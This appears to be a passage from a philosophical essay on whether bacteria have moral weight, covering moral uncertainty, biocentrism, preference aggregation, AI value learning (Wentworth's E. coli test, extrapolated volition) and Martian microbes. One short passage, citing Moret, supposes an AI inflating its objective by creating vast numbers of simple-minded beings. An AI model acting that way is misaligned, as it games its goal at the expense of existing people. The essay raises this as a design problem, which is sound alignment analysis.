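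A similar thing happens with moral weights. Suppose you give a 1% chance to the moral view that a bacterium matters as much as a human, and a 99% chance to the view that it matters only 10⁻²² as much. You can then calculate in two ways:

- Fix the value of a human at 1. A bacterium is worth 0.01 on average, so all bacteria together are worth 10²⁸ humans and vastly outweigh humanity.
- Fix the value of a bacterium at 1. A human is worth about 10²² on average, so 8 billion humans are worth about 8 × 10³¹ bacteria and outweigh all 10³⁰ of them by 80 to 1.

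You are equally unsure in both calculations, but the answer depends on which unit you choose, and neither moral view gives a reason to prefer one unit to the other.

As Tomasik recognises, this objection applies when people are unsure what matters, not when they are unsure about facts. If feeling is simply present or absent, and you already know how much a feeling bacterium would matter, the wager still works. The objection therefore undermines Tomasik's original figures, one of which was the chance that he would value bacteria highly, but it does not affect the calculation in the previous section if p and w have definite meanings. Tomasik now thinks that many disagreements about consciousness are really about what to care about. If he is right, the objection applies much more widely.

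He suggests instead that we stop asking whether bacteria are sentient. He argues that minds become more complex gradually and no small addition suddenly makes something conscious, so our concern should also fall gradually for simpler organisms, without reaching zero. He gives a bacterium a tiny weight, and would probably let a vast number of bacteria be born and die to spare one mosquito the same fate.

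The graded view avoids drawing an arbitrary line, but the number of bacteria still matters. There are about 10¹⁹ insects, so insects outweigh bacteria only if one insect counts for more than a hundred billion bacteria. Tomasik expects animals to matter more in total, but he doesn't derive the weight that would guarantee it.

He also points out that the answer seldom affects what to do, since most actions that reduce animal suffering would reduce any bacterial suffering too. Even where bacteria are the only concern, killing the ones on your skin may only increase the number that eventually die, because it leaves their food for others.

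### Sebo's two conclusions

The philosopher Jeff Sebo asks what large numbers of small beings mean for utilitarians, who think people should produce as much pleasure and as little pain as possible in total. Derek Parfit pointed out a difficulty with such totals in 1984. Two million people with 999,999 units of pleasure each seem better than one million with a million each. But if you keep doubling the population and taking one unit from each person, you end up preferring an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living, which Parfit called the repugnant conclusion.

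In *The Rebugnant Conclusion*, Sebo (2023) applies the same reasoning to other species. If a large population of ants would have more pleasure in total than a small population of humans, utilitarians should prefer the ants, other things being equal.

A further problem is that microbes probably feel nothing, yet a large enough population of them can have more expected welfare than any group of animals, however small the chance that they feel. Sebo calls this Pascal's bugging, after Eliezer Yudkowsky's story of Pascal's mugging, in which a mugger asks you for $10 and promises to bring back more tomorrow. You don't believe him, so he promises a larger sum. If his promises grow faster than your doubts, then by standard decision theory you should eventually hand over the money.

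Sebo thinks that utilitarians should accept both conclusions in theory. He argues that people would probably find them absurd even if they were true, because humans are biased toward their own species and bad at grasping large numbers. In practice, he doubts that utilitarians will often have to put microbes first, because people know almost nothing about how to help microbes and protecting humanity may do more for the welfare of all beings in the long run. But he adds that even a tiny amount of knowledge might mean that utilitarians still have to include microbes in the calculation.

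His main example of such a microbe is the nematode, a microscopic worm with about 300 nerve cells, while *E. coli* has none. Someone could therefore accept what he says about nematodes and still think the chance that bacteria feel is many orders of magnitude smaller.

According to Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, Sebo's book *The Moral Circle* (2025) also treats the moral standing of microbes as a real possibility. One of its chapters is called "If you might matter, we should assume you do". Yet Sebo finds it plausible that he is often permitted to neglect this possibility, and he denies that he should spend his life looking after his body's microbes.

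Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong criticize Sebo and Birch for leading readers towards a radical conclusion and then backing away from it. Sebo says that people's moral faculties are outdated, so he can't easily rely on the sense that caring for every microbe would be absurd. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong write that taking antibiotics would seem monstrous if microbes had equal weight. Birch wants panels of citizens to decide which precautions are proportionate, and such panels would presumably favour humans. Suppose instead that seats were allotted by each group's expected total feeling. If insects are 10% likely to feel, and feel a millionth as much as humans do, they would get about a hundred seats for every human seat. On Tomasik's original figures, bacteria would get about 600 million.

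They don't say whether readers should accept the radical conclusion or reject the principles that lead to it. Their criticism is fair to Sebo's chapter title, since nobody can act as if every remote possibility were true. It is less fair to his point about ignorance. Suppose that an action affects n bacteria, and let d be the chance that it makes things better for them minus the chance that it makes things worse. If the gain and the loss would be equally large, the expected effect is proportional to

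n × p × w × d.

For bacteria, d is very hard to distinguish from zero. Letting fertiliser run into a pond might create billions of pleasant lives or billions of miserable ones, so even a huge total for p, w and the number of bacteria gives no reason to add the fertiliser or keep it out.

### Microbes as a problem for biocentrists

Biocentrists can't dismiss bacteria by saying that they probably feel nothing, because on their view being alive is enough for moral standing. They can drop p from the calculation, but the result then depends on w. In *Looking through the microscope*, Wienhues (2022), who is sympathetic to biocentrism, examines three difficulties that microbes create for it.

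One question is how much a microbe matters. If every organism counts equally, the interests of bacteria will outweigh everyone else's. Robin Attfield, a biocentrist who judges actions by their consequences, avoids this by giving bacteria "an almost infinitesimal moral significance", so that even large groups of them don't outweigh sentient beings. Wienhues worries that this makes their moral standing meaningless in practice, and that biocentrism then leads to much the same decisions as sentientism.

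In 2017, John Nolt objected to Attfield's phrase, arguing that one living thing's welfare can't be infinitely greater than another's. But he also thought that being alive and healthy can't be measured on the same scale as having good experiences. If so, no number of bacteria has more total welfare than a healthy human, but some very large number doesn't have less either, because the two amounts may not be comparable.

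Wienhues would give up the scale altogether. On her view, a wolf and a bacterium are neither equal nor unequal in moral significance. A wolf's complex mind gives people reasons to treat it in certain ways. Other reasons apply to bacteria, depending on what the bacteria need and how people are related to them. This seems right about the wolf, but a doctor who has to choose between a patient and an infection still needs to know which reasons are stronger.

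Many biocentrists would say that the doctor is helping the patient defend himself. Most of them allow people to kill a dangerous attacker if they have taken reasonable care to avoid the danger. Wienhues doubts that this comparison works for microbes. People can usually avoid tigers but not bacteria, and even an ordinary precaution like handwashing kills bacteria. Each use of antibiotics also kills many harmless gut bacteria, which in this comparison are bystanders. She concludes that self-defence may be the wrong way to justify medicine, not that medicine is wrong.

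It remains unclear whether a single microbe is the right thing to care about. Charles Cockell, who has defended the rights of microbes, thinks protecting each one would be absurd, since people couldn't even sit in a chair without harming some. He values microbial communities and species instead. Wienhues replies that individual microbes could still have moral standing even if people can't avoid harming them.

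She takes more seriously the question of what counts as one microbe when cells keep dividing. If a billion descendants of one cell counted as a single being, there would be only about 10²¹ such beings on Earth, and each could have a billion times more weight before bacteria outweighed humanity. Wienhues suggests that biocentrists can avoid counting by asking how much land and other resources humans may fairly take from the rest of life. That question is useful for planning a nature reserve, but not for deciding what to do about an infection.

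### Keeping the numbers under control

One option for people who find it absurd for bacteria to outweigh humanity is to ignore any probability below some threshold, such as one in a billion. This would deal with Pascal's bugging if the chance that bacteria feel is below the threshold, but Thompson's circle makes that hard to show. Ignoring small probabilities can also be dangerous in other cases. Suppose a million factories each run a one-in-a-billion risk of an accident that would kill a million people. If every owner ignores the risk, the expected number of deaths across all the factories is a thousand.

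A different approach is a lexical ranking, in which no number of lesser interests can outweigh a greater one, just as a dictionary puts every word beginning with A before any word beginning with B. A biocentrist might rank the interests of sentient beings above those of all other living things. Taken strictly, this means that a person's mildest wish outweighs the survival of every bacterium on Earth, leaving aside the harm to humans and animals. The ranking also doesn't help with the possibility that bacteria feel, because if they do, their interests belong in the higher class and their numbers matter again.

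We could instead rank human feelings above any number of bacterial ones. But between bacteria and humans there are amoebae, worms, insects, mice and many other creatures, and somewhere in that series one species would have to count infinitely more than a slightly simpler one. That is hard to believe, especially if feeling comes in degrees.

Steep discounting avoids such a jump. A bacterium can count for something, as long as p × w stays below 8 × 10⁻²¹. There may be a good reason for so steep a discount. *E. coli* has a few seconds of memory and a handful of signalling proteins, and a human brain has tens of billions of nerve cells, so an enormous difference in how much they can feel would not be surprising. Without such a reason, the usual complaint that people pick the discount to get the answer they want would be fair. But nobody can show that the difference in feeling is large enough,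 and a population a million times larger would require a discount a million times steeper.

The most radical option is to refuse to add up the bacteria's claims. Someone could instead compare a person's claim with each bacterium's separately, and help the person because no single bacterium has nearly as much to lose. Many people think this way about small harms, and wouldn't let someone die to spare any number of others a mild headache. But most people also think it is better to save five lives than one, so refusing to add in every case is too strong.

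A more moderate rule is to add up claims only when each is large enough to compare with the claim on the other side. Five lives can then outweigh one, but no number of headaches can, and neither can any number of bacteria if each has very little to lose. Unlike a discount, this rule still works if there turn out to be a million times more bacteria than anyone thought. But it has a version of the ranking's problem, because a long series of slightly smaller claims connects a death to a headache, and it's unclear where in the series claims stop being comparable with a death.

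Under the moderate rule, bacteria's claims can still affect a choice when no stronger claims compete with them. Suppose a technician has finished an experiment and can either sterilise a dish of bacteria or, without harming or inconveniencing anyone, leave it in a safe place where they will go on living. A biocentrist who accepts the rule has a reason, however slight, to leave the dish alone.

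## Including the goals of cells in a choice about the future

Suppose someone is about to shape the long-run future and wants to give others what they want. If she includes bacteria, she has to work out what bacteria want and how much weight to give that relative to what everyone else wants. The AI researcher John Wentworth turned the first problem into a test in *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* (johnswentworth, 2018).

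AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what people value. Wentworth asks anyone who has a method for this to try it on *E. coli*. That person plays the AI, with a powerful brain and plenty of resources, and must satisfy the values of four or five cells on a microscope slide.

### What would satisfy a few cells?

Wentworth thinks that someone helping a cell should serve the fixed ways of behaving that natural selection gave it, rather than make it reproduce as fast as it can. He sees reproduction as evolution's target, not the cell's. The cell's behaviors only approximate that target, because they tended to produce many descendants where its ancestors lived. He thinks a helper should serve them even in new surroundings, where they may no longer lead to more descendants. Similarly, people who use contraception wouldn't want an AI to give them as many children as possible.

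Helping a cell reproduce can require something different from serving the circuit that controls its swimming. Adler's mutants crowd around galactose but can't use it. A sugar they could digest would help them reproduce, while galactose would give the circuit what it responds to. If you kept releasing more attractant throughout the water, as experimenters did in 1974, the cells would keep making long runs as if conditions kept improving, even though the water was no better a place for them to live.

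Freestone, in an essay on evolution and AI, argues that everything an organism does derives from self-perpetuation, not from two separate targets, because an organism that put anything else first would soon stop existing. One example is *Aliivibrio fischeri*, a glowing bacterium that lives inside the Hawaiian bobtail squid. The bacteria constantly release a signalling substance, and they glow when enough of it builds up around them, which normally means they are crowded together inside a squid. Their light hides the squid's outline from predators below, and the squid feeds them sugar.

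But these bacteria also glow in a crowded flask, where no squid feeds them. Someone trying to help them would have to decide whether to let them glow or save them the energy. Freestone's argument explains why the glow evolved but doesn't settle that choice. Freestone also thinks even self-perpetuation isn't a goal in the full sense.

EulersApprentice, a commenter on Wentworth's post, suggested a way to discover a cell's values by experiment. You would isolate each of the cell's 1,000 to 4,000 proteins and list what each one does to the cell's chemistry. Any effect that ten or more proteins produce would be a candidate value. You would then draw a chart of causes and effects. A condition with many causes and few effects would be more likely to be one that the cell values for its own sake, since it doesn't seem to be a means to anything else.

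Waste products also fit this description. Nearly every reaction in a cell releases heat, which passes into the water and does little more for the cell. By this test, warming the water would be one of the things *E. coli* values most. To exclude heat, you would already need to know which effects are goals and which are by-products.

### Whether the question has an answer

Wentworth expected people to object that a cell is too simple to learn or reflect, and he replied that humans will have the same problem once the questions become hard enough.

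Paul Christiano, another AI researcher, disagreed. He argued that a person shown several slightly wiser versions of herself can try to say which best captures what she really values. That version can then choose a still wiser one, and so on. Christiano admitted that this process might stall or reach a crazy result, but with *E. coli* it can't begin. Failing to help a cell is therefore little evidence about whether the process would work for people.

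Wentworth accepted that a cell is useless for testing this method. But he thought that if researchers lack the tools to think about a single cell's values, they presumably also lack the tools to tell whether a chain of ever wiser humans would end up with human values.

That may be true, but it assumes the cell has values for the tools to find. Another commenter, mako yass, argued that a correct procedure for finding a system's desires shouldn't return any answer for *E. coli*, and that imagining one might lead researchers further from understanding desires. This seems right as a standard for such procedures. Any behaviour, even a marble's, maximises some function, so a procedure that always returns an answer doesn't show that the system wants anything.

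The AI researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that people can also answer questions. Wentworth replied that a cell might answer by swimming up one of two channels on a chip. But Adler's mutants, which can't use galactose, would presumably still choose the channel with galactose every time. If a person kept choosing food that did her no good, you could tell her so and ask again, but you can't explain this to a cell.

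### A weighted sum without a unit

Even if the decision-maker settled on an objective for each cell, she would have to combine the cells' objectives with everyone else's. The usual way is the weighted sum W = Σwᵢuᵢ, which multiplies each individual's score uᵢ by a weight wᵢ and adds up the results. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal welfare, individualistic ethics, and interpersonal comparisons of utility*, gave the best-known argument for such a sum. In its standard form, his theorem has three conditions:

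1. Each individual ranks gambles as if maximising the average value of some utility function, with each possible outcome counting in proportion to its probability.
2. The decision-maker ranks gambles in the same way, with a utility function of her own.
3. If every individual is indifferent between two gambles, so is she. If every individual prefers one of them, so does she.

The third condition means that the decision-maker's score for an outcome depends only on the individuals' scores. Each individual scores an even chance of outcome A or outcome B halfway between A and B, and by the second condition, so does the decision-maker. The rule that turns the individuals' scores into hers therefore always turns halfway points into halfway points, so it has to be a weighted sum, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the ranking.

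*E. coli* meets the first condition only because someone can fit a utility function to its behaviour. *Harsanyi Utilitarian Theorems without Tears* discusses what the philosopher John Broome calls the "standard objection" to Harsanyi, which is that the numbers in the sum may be unrelated to anyone's well-being. A fair reply in the case of people is that they often prefer what is good for them, but this reply works for a cell only if one of the disputed theories of biological interests is correct.

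The sum also needs a unit. As *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains, an individual's preferences fix a utility function only up to a change of the form

u′ = au + b, where a is positive.

Suppose that a cell scores 0 if it dies and 1 if it thrives. Scores of 0 and 1,000 would fit its behaviour equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit put the same days in the same order despite their different zero points and degree sizes. But if the weight given to the cell's score stays the same, switching to the larger scores makes the cell count a thousand times as much, although nothing about it has changed.

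"Give everyone equal weight" isn't yet a rule anyone can follow. *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024) notes that no version of Harsanyi's theorem could guarantee equal weights without giving the size of the utility numbers a meaning of its own. Peitler and Schlag (2024), in *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation*, also point out that Harsanyi showed that there must be weights but not what they are. Harsanyi thought that how much we know about the individuals determines whether the weights have an objective basis or rest on value judgments.

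In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa wrote that there seems to be no "outside thing" that two people could both measure to compare their units of utility. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) try to supply one. They look for a change that adds the same amount to an individual's utility wherever they start, and use it as a common unit.

Sugar could provide a common unit for people and bacteria if, unrealistically, each extra milligram were always worth the same amount to a given person, and likewise to a given cell. The unit could then be the value of one milligram to that person or cell. But a person wouldn't notice a milligram of sugar, whereas a single bacterium could use it to found an enormous population, so a shared unit doesn't necessarily measure what matters.

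Caradonna and Raines show that three well-known ways of adding up preferences differ only in their choice of unit, and that choosing between them takes further economic or moral reasons. They don't claim that their units measure what anyone feels. Economics offers little help in comparing people and cells, so how much weight each gets is a moral choice.

### Stretching every scale to the same length

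One popular choice is relative utilitarianism. It sets each individual's worst possible outcome at 0 and the best at 1, then adds up the scores. Peitler and Schlag motivate it with a case from the economist David Pearce. Four children in a kindergarten would get 1,001 toys each under plan x and 1,000 each under plan y. A fifth child has a fatal illness that only plan y would cure. Four of the five children prefer x, but almost anyone would choose y.

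Relative utilitarianism can explain why plan y is better. Let dying score 0 for each child, 1,000 toys score 0.999, and 1,001 toys score 1. If being cured scores close to 1, plan x gets a total of 4 and plan y gets almost 5. On this common scale, four children gain very little from plan x, while the fifth loses nearly everything.

Now include bacteria. Let a cell's worst outcome, perhaps early death, score 0 and its best outcome score 1. A person's scale also runs from 0 to 1, although it may stretch from years of agony to a long and happy life. With about 10³⁰ bacteria and 8 × 10⁹ people, the ratio is

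10³⁰ / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 10²⁰,

so cells outweigh humanity by about a hundred billion billion to one. Suppose a policy would move every bacterium up its scale by one part in 10²⁰. The total gain would be 10¹⁰, which is more than the loss from moving every person on Earth from the best possible life to the worst.

This calculation counts goals and leaves out the chance that bacteria feel anything, so cells would outweigh people even if everyone knew that cells feel nothing.

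The result can be even stranger if the scale covers only the available options. With two options, everyone with a preference gives 1 to the option they prefer and 0 to the other, so adding the scores is the same as counting votes. In the kindergarten, plan x would win by four to one. Two bacteria that would get slightly more sugar under one option could outvote a patient who would die under it.

Peitler and Schlag prove that the stretched scales follow from a short list of conditions. One of them, anonymity, requires the ranking to stay the same if two individuals swap preferences. Among people, this is fair, since it shouldn't matter whether Anna or Ben is ill. Applied to a person and a bacterium, it means that full success for the bacterium matters as much as full success for the person. Anyone who doubts this can leave bacteria off the list of individuals or give them shorter scales, but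 Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine how short those scales should be.

Another of the three methods, the Nash social welfare function, multiplies gains instead of adding them. If all of one cell's gains are multiplied by a thousand, the product for every outcome also grows a thousandfold and the ranking doesn't change, so this method doesn't need a common unit. But doubling one cell's gain counts as much as doubling one person's gain, and bacteria would dominate again.

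### How counting heads rewards copying

In ideal conditions, *E. coli* can divide every 20 minutes, or 72 times a day. If nothing stopped it, one cell would have

2⁷² ≈ 4.7 × 10²¹

descendants after a day, and they would weigh about 4,700 tonnes. Food would run out long before that. But after only 11 hours and 33 divisions, there would be about 8.6 billion cells, which is more than the number of people on Earth. They would weigh about nine milligrams. If every cell's scale is as long as a person's, a speck of bacteria lighter than a grain of rice outweighs humanity.

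Larger numbers often strengthen a claim. A town of 2,000 people usually has a better claim to a hospital than a village of 200. But bacteria are easy to breed, so anyone who wanted the future to suit a certain goal could strengthen its claim by breeding organisms that share it. Similarly, if the decision-maker wants to satisfy as many goals as possible, her easiest option is to fill the world with things whose goals are easy to satisfy.

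Taking the average instead of the total still leaves a temptation to multiply bacteria. Suppose people achieve 60% of what they want and bacteria achieve 90%. With equal numbers of each, the average is 75%. As the bacteria multiply, the average rises toward 90%, even if no person or bacterium does any better.

Moret's *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* describes this problem for computer minds. If an AI had to satisfy everyone who would exist after it acted, it could create huge numbers of minds with very simple wishes and ignore everybody else. Moret proposes that the AI instead act at each moment on the wishes of those who already exist, counting new beings only once they exist. Those already present could then refuse to let the AI create huge numbers of simple minds.

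This protects against copies that the AI decides to make, but cells divide on their own. If the list included bacteria, it would have to grow every time one divided. Bacteria would also be the overwhelming majority from the start, so their goals would control the outcome even if they never multiplied.

The decision-maker could instead split a cell's weight between its daughters. If the first cell has weight w, each descendant has weight w/2ᵏ after k divisions, and the clone as a whole still has weight w, so copying gains it nothing. However, the weights depend on when she starts the count, because all living bacteria descend from common ancestors. A cell deep underground that hadn't divided for a thousand years would also count for vastly more than one that had been dividing in a person's gut over the same period.

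Human twins are a problem for this remedy too. Identical twins come from one embryo that split, but nobody thinks each twin counts for half a person. Each has a separate life that can go well or badly, and one twin's survival doesn't make up for the other's death. Whether the same is true of two daughter cells depends on whether each has something of its own to lose, and we can't learn that by counting cells.

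### Genes, cells, clones or types of goal

Mary Chernyshenko, who also commented on Wentworth's test, asked whether a helper should satisfy each of five bacteria or the population of five. She added that one could also move up to the ecosystem, or down to whatever the cells carry. Selection can favour different things for a gene, a cell and a lineage, so these may have different goals, and each choice also gives a different count. Take a flask with a billion *E. coli* that all descend from one cell:

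| What counts as one | Approximate total for the flask |
|---|---|
| Each copy of a gene | 4 trillion |
| Each cell | 1 billion |
| Each clone | 1, or a million if every new mutation starts another clone |
| Each type of goal | 1 if every cell's only goal is self-perpetuation, but more if each chemical it seeks is a separate goal |

Counting genes would give bacteria more weight, but it would also give people more weight, since a human body has trillions of cells that contain genes. A tall person would usually count for more than a short one because they have more cells. A plasmid could also come to count for more by copying itself inside a cell, whether or not this helped the cell.

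Counting clones as one limits how much weight a cell's goals gain when it copies itself, but only if small differences between copies are ignored. *E. coli* picks up roughly one new mutation in every thousand divisions, so growing a billion cells from one produces about a million mutations. Most of these don't change how a cell behaves, and it would be odd for one harmless change in its DNA to give a cell as much weight as all the unmutated cells combined.

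If the decision-maker counted types of goal, copying would not give a goal more weight, because a billion cells that seek sugar would count no more than one. But a billion people's wish to avoid torture would count as one wish, so she would have no more reason to spare all of them than to spare one. She would also need a way to tell goals apart. If Freestone is right that there is ultimately only one goal, she would count one for all living things, from bacteria to humans. If she follows Wentworth and counts each organism's fixed approximations, there could be millions.

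None of these units suits every purpose. Counting individuals seems right for people because each person has a life of their own. That reason applies to cells only if a cell also has something at stake for itself.

### Agreements that bacteria can't make

Another reason to include someone's goals is that you need their cooperation. Two neighbours who want to use the same well can fight over it or agree to take turns. If they agree, each gives weight to what the other wants without having to decide how much the other matters morally. But each must understand the agreement, keep to it and respond if the other breaks it.

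Bacteria can't do any of this. The glowing bacteria and the squid come closest to a bargain, because each supplies something the other needs. But the bacteria glow when they are crowded, whether or not a squid has fed them, so they aren't giving light in exchange for food.

When doctors prescribe fewer antibiotics, resistant strains may spread more slowly because resistance gives cells less of an advantage over others. This can also look like a negotiation in which the bacteria respond to better treatment, but no bacterium gives up resistance in return for anything, and the doctors have nobody to bargain with.

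A rule based only on agreements gives bacteria no weight of their own. People would still protect the bacteria in their gut or in the soil because they depend on them, much as a brewer looks after yeast.

The same rule would also exclude babies and people with severe cognitive disabilities, who can't make agreements either. Someone could include them because their families would object to their exclusion, but that is the wrong reason to care about a baby, and it would leave out an orphan nobody wanted. The ability to bargain may explain whose cooperation a decision-maker needs, but it isn't a good test of who matters.

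### Whose values to extrapolate

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a very advanced AI should do what people would want if they knew more, had more time to think and understood themselves better. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* gives the example of a friend who asks you to fetch orange juice from the refrigerator when there is only lemonade. You bring the lemonade because you expect that she would ask for it if she knew what you know. Yudkowsky's AI would make similar predictions for everyone alive, and would act only where the predicted wishes largely agree.

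Only living humans would have their wishes extrapolated. Arbital gives three reasons for leaving out other mammals, and these reasons apply to bacteria at least as well. Including other mammals might be an irreversible mistake, whereas if they are left out, humans who knew more could still choose to protect them. Their extrapolated wishes might also be very strange. Finally, they aren't taking part in the project, so they can't protest or withdraw their support.

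Under this proposal, bacteria get whatever protection people would want for them after enough thought, which might be more than none. Arbital suggests that a minority who cared strongly about animals could prevail if most people had little to gain from harming animals. Similarly, a few convinced biocentrists might secure a reserve for microbes in a place nobody else needed, but they would be unlikely to stop people from taking antibiotics.

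The proposal also deals fairly well with uncertainty about whether bacteria feel. If they do, and the AI can discover this, the improved humans would know it too, though they might not care.

Moret thinks this risk is too great. He compares Yudkowsky's proposal with one that extrapolates only the wishes of men. Men might decide, after long reflection, to treat women fairly, but women would have good reason not to rely on that. He thinks animals have even less reason to rely on humans, given how people treat them on farms. He also points out that Arbital includes young children and isolated tribes, who have no more power over the project than animals do. One of Arbital's reasons for including these people is that they will be present in the future the AI shapes, which is also true of bacteria.

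Moret would extrapolate the wishes of all sentient beings, including future ones once they exist. Since nobody can be sure which beings are sentient, he would include anything with a non-negligible chance of being sentient. He lists humans, animals and possible digital minds, but not bacteria.

Under Moret's proposal, bacteria get weight of their own only if the chance that they feel is "non-negligible", so whether they qualify depends on what that term means. If they do, every bacterium has to be included. Moret accepts that a large enough number of simple minds could overwhelm everybody else's wishes, so he would need to give each bacterium a tiny weight. He argues for including beings that might be sentient because some chance of harm is worse than none, which is a reason to give bacteria some weight but doesn't establish how much.

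Including bacteria could also leave the AI with little to do. According to Arbital, the AI should leave alone any matter on which people's improved wishes don't agree, such as the best pizza topping. A patient wants to be rid of an infection, and the bacteria, if they want anything, presumably want to grow. If the wishes of both counted, they would not agree on curing her.

It is also unclear what a cell would want if it understood more. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines humans who devote themselves to serving ants. They set up a council to work out what ants would want if they understood everything humans understand. Based on the council's best guess, engineers build spaceships that carry some ants at close to the speed of light, so that time passes more slowly for them and they can watch other colonies develop. Conitzer doubts that the council's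 question is meaningful, because an ant that could understand spaceships would have to be very different from an actual ant. The council might give up and aim for as much pleasure and as little pain as possible, but that would reflect its own view of what is good for ants.

Moret replies to worries of this kind that humans can't work out their own improved wishes either, so an AI would have to add abilities to its models of both humans and animals. But a person already has opinions that new facts can change, while *E. coli* has only a few seconds of chemical memory and a rule for when to tumble. To find out what it would want if it could think, an AI would have to add nearly the whole mind. Two programmers could add different minds to a model of the same cell, one that loved exploring and one that wanted only to be left in peace, and nothing in the cell would show which was right.

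## Microbes on Mars and life sent to other planets

Some people want to settle Mars or warm it, which might kill any microbes that live there. Others want to send microbes from Earth to lifeless planets. These are the only long-term plans in which the moral standing of microbes has become a practical question.

### What the rover found

In July 2024, NASA's Perseverance rover found leopard-like spots on a Martian rock called Cheyava Falls. Microbes on Earth can leave similar marks. In 2025, NASA announced that the rock contained a potential biosignature, a feature that may have a biological origin but needs more study.

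Geo News' *Nasa rover takes a closer look at organic carbon on Mars* (2026) describes a later study of this rock and another about 100 metres away. The mudstone formed perhaps 3.2 to 3.8 billion years ago. It contains complex carbon that can form with or without life, and Kyle Uckert, who co-led the study, said the result doesn't favour either origin. The rover's instruments can't determine how the carbon formed, so scientists need to study the samples on Earth. But Grossman (2026), in *NASA seems to be backing away from hunting for life on Mars*, reports that NASA's changing priorities have made the future of the search uncertain. In August 2026, researchers at a conference in Florence presented further possible signs of ancient microbes, according to Euronews' *Was there ever life on Mars?* (2026).

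Even if microbes did make these marks, they died billions of years ago. Their remains would have great scientific value, but nothing can go well or badly for a fossil. Native microbes could have moral standing only if some are still alive, and nobody has found living microbes on Mars.

### What planetary protection is for

Reason's *Does Mars Have Rights?* quotes the 1967 Outer Space Treaty, which requires countries to explore other worlds "so as to avoid their harmful contamination". They must also avoid harming Earth's environment with material they bring back. The Committee on Space Research, an international scientific body, publishes more detailed guidelines. Their two main purposes are to keep Earth microbes from spoiling the search for life elsewhere and to protect Earth from anything dangerous in returned samples.

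Neither purpose depends on Martian microbes mattering for their own sake, and both are compatible with a biologist killing one to examine it. In *Planetary protection*, the astrobiologist Charles Cockell points out that planetary protection rules could be based on ethical principles instead of the needs of science.

The basis for the rules would matter once scientists finished their work. According to Reason's *Why We Should Terraform the Galaxy*, the philosopher Kelly Smith accepts that the scientific value of Martian life would justify great caution at first. But he questions whether people would still have to protect the microbes after answering the main scientific questions, and he calls the policy of leaving Mars alone "Mariomania".

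Gros (2016), in *Developing Ecospheres on Transiently Habitable Planets*, says the scientific reason also doesn't apply to planets too far away for anyone to study in depth.

### Why leave Mars to its microbes?

The astronomer Carl Sagan thought that if there is life on Mars, people should do nothing with the planet. The MIT Press Reader's *The Thorny Ethics of Planetary Engineering* quotes his remark that Mars would belong to the Martians, "even if the Martians are only microbes". The reason he gave was that an independent biology so close to Earth would be "a treasure beyond assessing", although his remark sounds as if the microbes have a right to the planet.

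Suppose a meteorite had carried life from one planet to the other, so that Martian microbes were distant relatives of *E. coli*. Each cell would have just as much to lose, but Mars would not have an independent biology. Sagan's reason therefore depends on Martian life being unique and on what people could learn from it, rather than on the interests of each cell.

The NASA astrobiologist Christopher McKay also emphasises knowledge. If Martian life had a separate origin, which he calls a "second genesis", he thinks studying it might benefit people more than settling the planet. Reason replies that finding a second origin so close to Earth would suggest that life is common, which would weaken the case for preserving Martian life. This is a fair point about rarity, but the next example might be light years away, so Martian life could still be the only alien life anyone could study.

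McKay also thinks that life has value in itself, even in microbes. According to a Santa Clara University profile, his reason is that humans belong to the tree of life and should respect its other branches. Martian microbes with a separate origin wouldn't be on that tree, so kinship is a weaker reason to value them than to value microbes related to us, even though we could learn more from them.

Nautilus reports that McKay, unlike Sagan, thinks people should actively help the microbes rather than leave them alone, and he has suggested making Mars more habitable for them. But warming the planet might kill cells that had adapted to the cold, even if their descendants eventually spread across it. The plan could benefit a lineage, or the richness of life on Mars, while harming most of the microbes alive when it began.

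In *The value of microorganisms*, Cockell bases an individual microbe's intrinsic value on "conation", a rudimentary kind of striving. *Duties to Extraterrestrial Microscopic Organisms* extends this to all life, whether or not it is related to life on Earth. In practice, however, he would protect communities of microbes rather than single cells, both on Earth and elsewhere.

It isn't clear how the value of individual microbes would give value to their community. Cells may strive in Cockell's sense, but a community of cells doesn't obviously strive for anything. If the community matters only because its members do, its importance depends on how many members it has.

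Suppose Mars has 10²⁰ microbes and Earth's 10³⁰ microbes live for a thousand years on average. About 3 × 10¹⁹ microbes would then die on Earth every second, so killing all the microbes on Mars would cause about as many deaths as occur on Earth in three seconds. Yet their extinction would seem a far greater loss, because that kind of life might exist nowhere else.

Uniqueness also helps to explain a contrast in Schwitzgebel's *The Moral Status of Alien Microbes, Plus a Thought about Artificial Life* (2022). Hardly anyone feels guilty about taking antibiotics, but people presumably shouldn't casually destroy alien microbes. Wienhues notes that some environmental philosophers think a species has value in itself and that its members therefore deserve some protection. On this view, the last cells of a unique lineage could matter much more than the same number of *E. coli*, even though a Martian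 cell has no more at stake than any other cell.

One way to test what people value is to imagine freezing samples of the microbes before settlers arrive, a precaution Reason recommends. Freezing would preserve the lineage and much of the scientific knowledge, but it wouldn't help the cells left outside or save the living community. Someone who values that community might object even if biologists had already studied every cell.

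### Mautner's duty to spread life

Directed panspermia means deliberately sending microbes to other planets to start life there. Lasers might push small probes to nearby stars, and magnetic or electric sails might slow them down when they arrived. The chemist Michael Mautner thinks that people have a duty to do this. Mautner, in *Life-Centered Ethics, and the Human Future in Space*, argues roughly as follows:

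1. If two things are identical in everything that anyone can observe, they are identical in fact.
2. Organisms behave as if they were pursuing survival and reproduction.
3. So survival and reproduction are, in effect, the purpose of life.
4. Humans are alive, so they share this purpose and should protect and spread life.

By the same reasoning, a marble's purpose is to reach the bottom of its bowl. A robot that maintained and copied itself would also have the purpose that Mautner attributes to organisms. Yet he says that replacing humans with robots would eliminate biological life, and he wants to preserve life based on genes and proteins, so he must value something besides observed behaviour. The last step, from purpose to duty, is doubtful too, since people who choose not to have children don't seem to have failed in a duty.

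Mautner proposes measuring the amount of life by adding up its mass over time:

BIOTA = ∫ B(t) dt,

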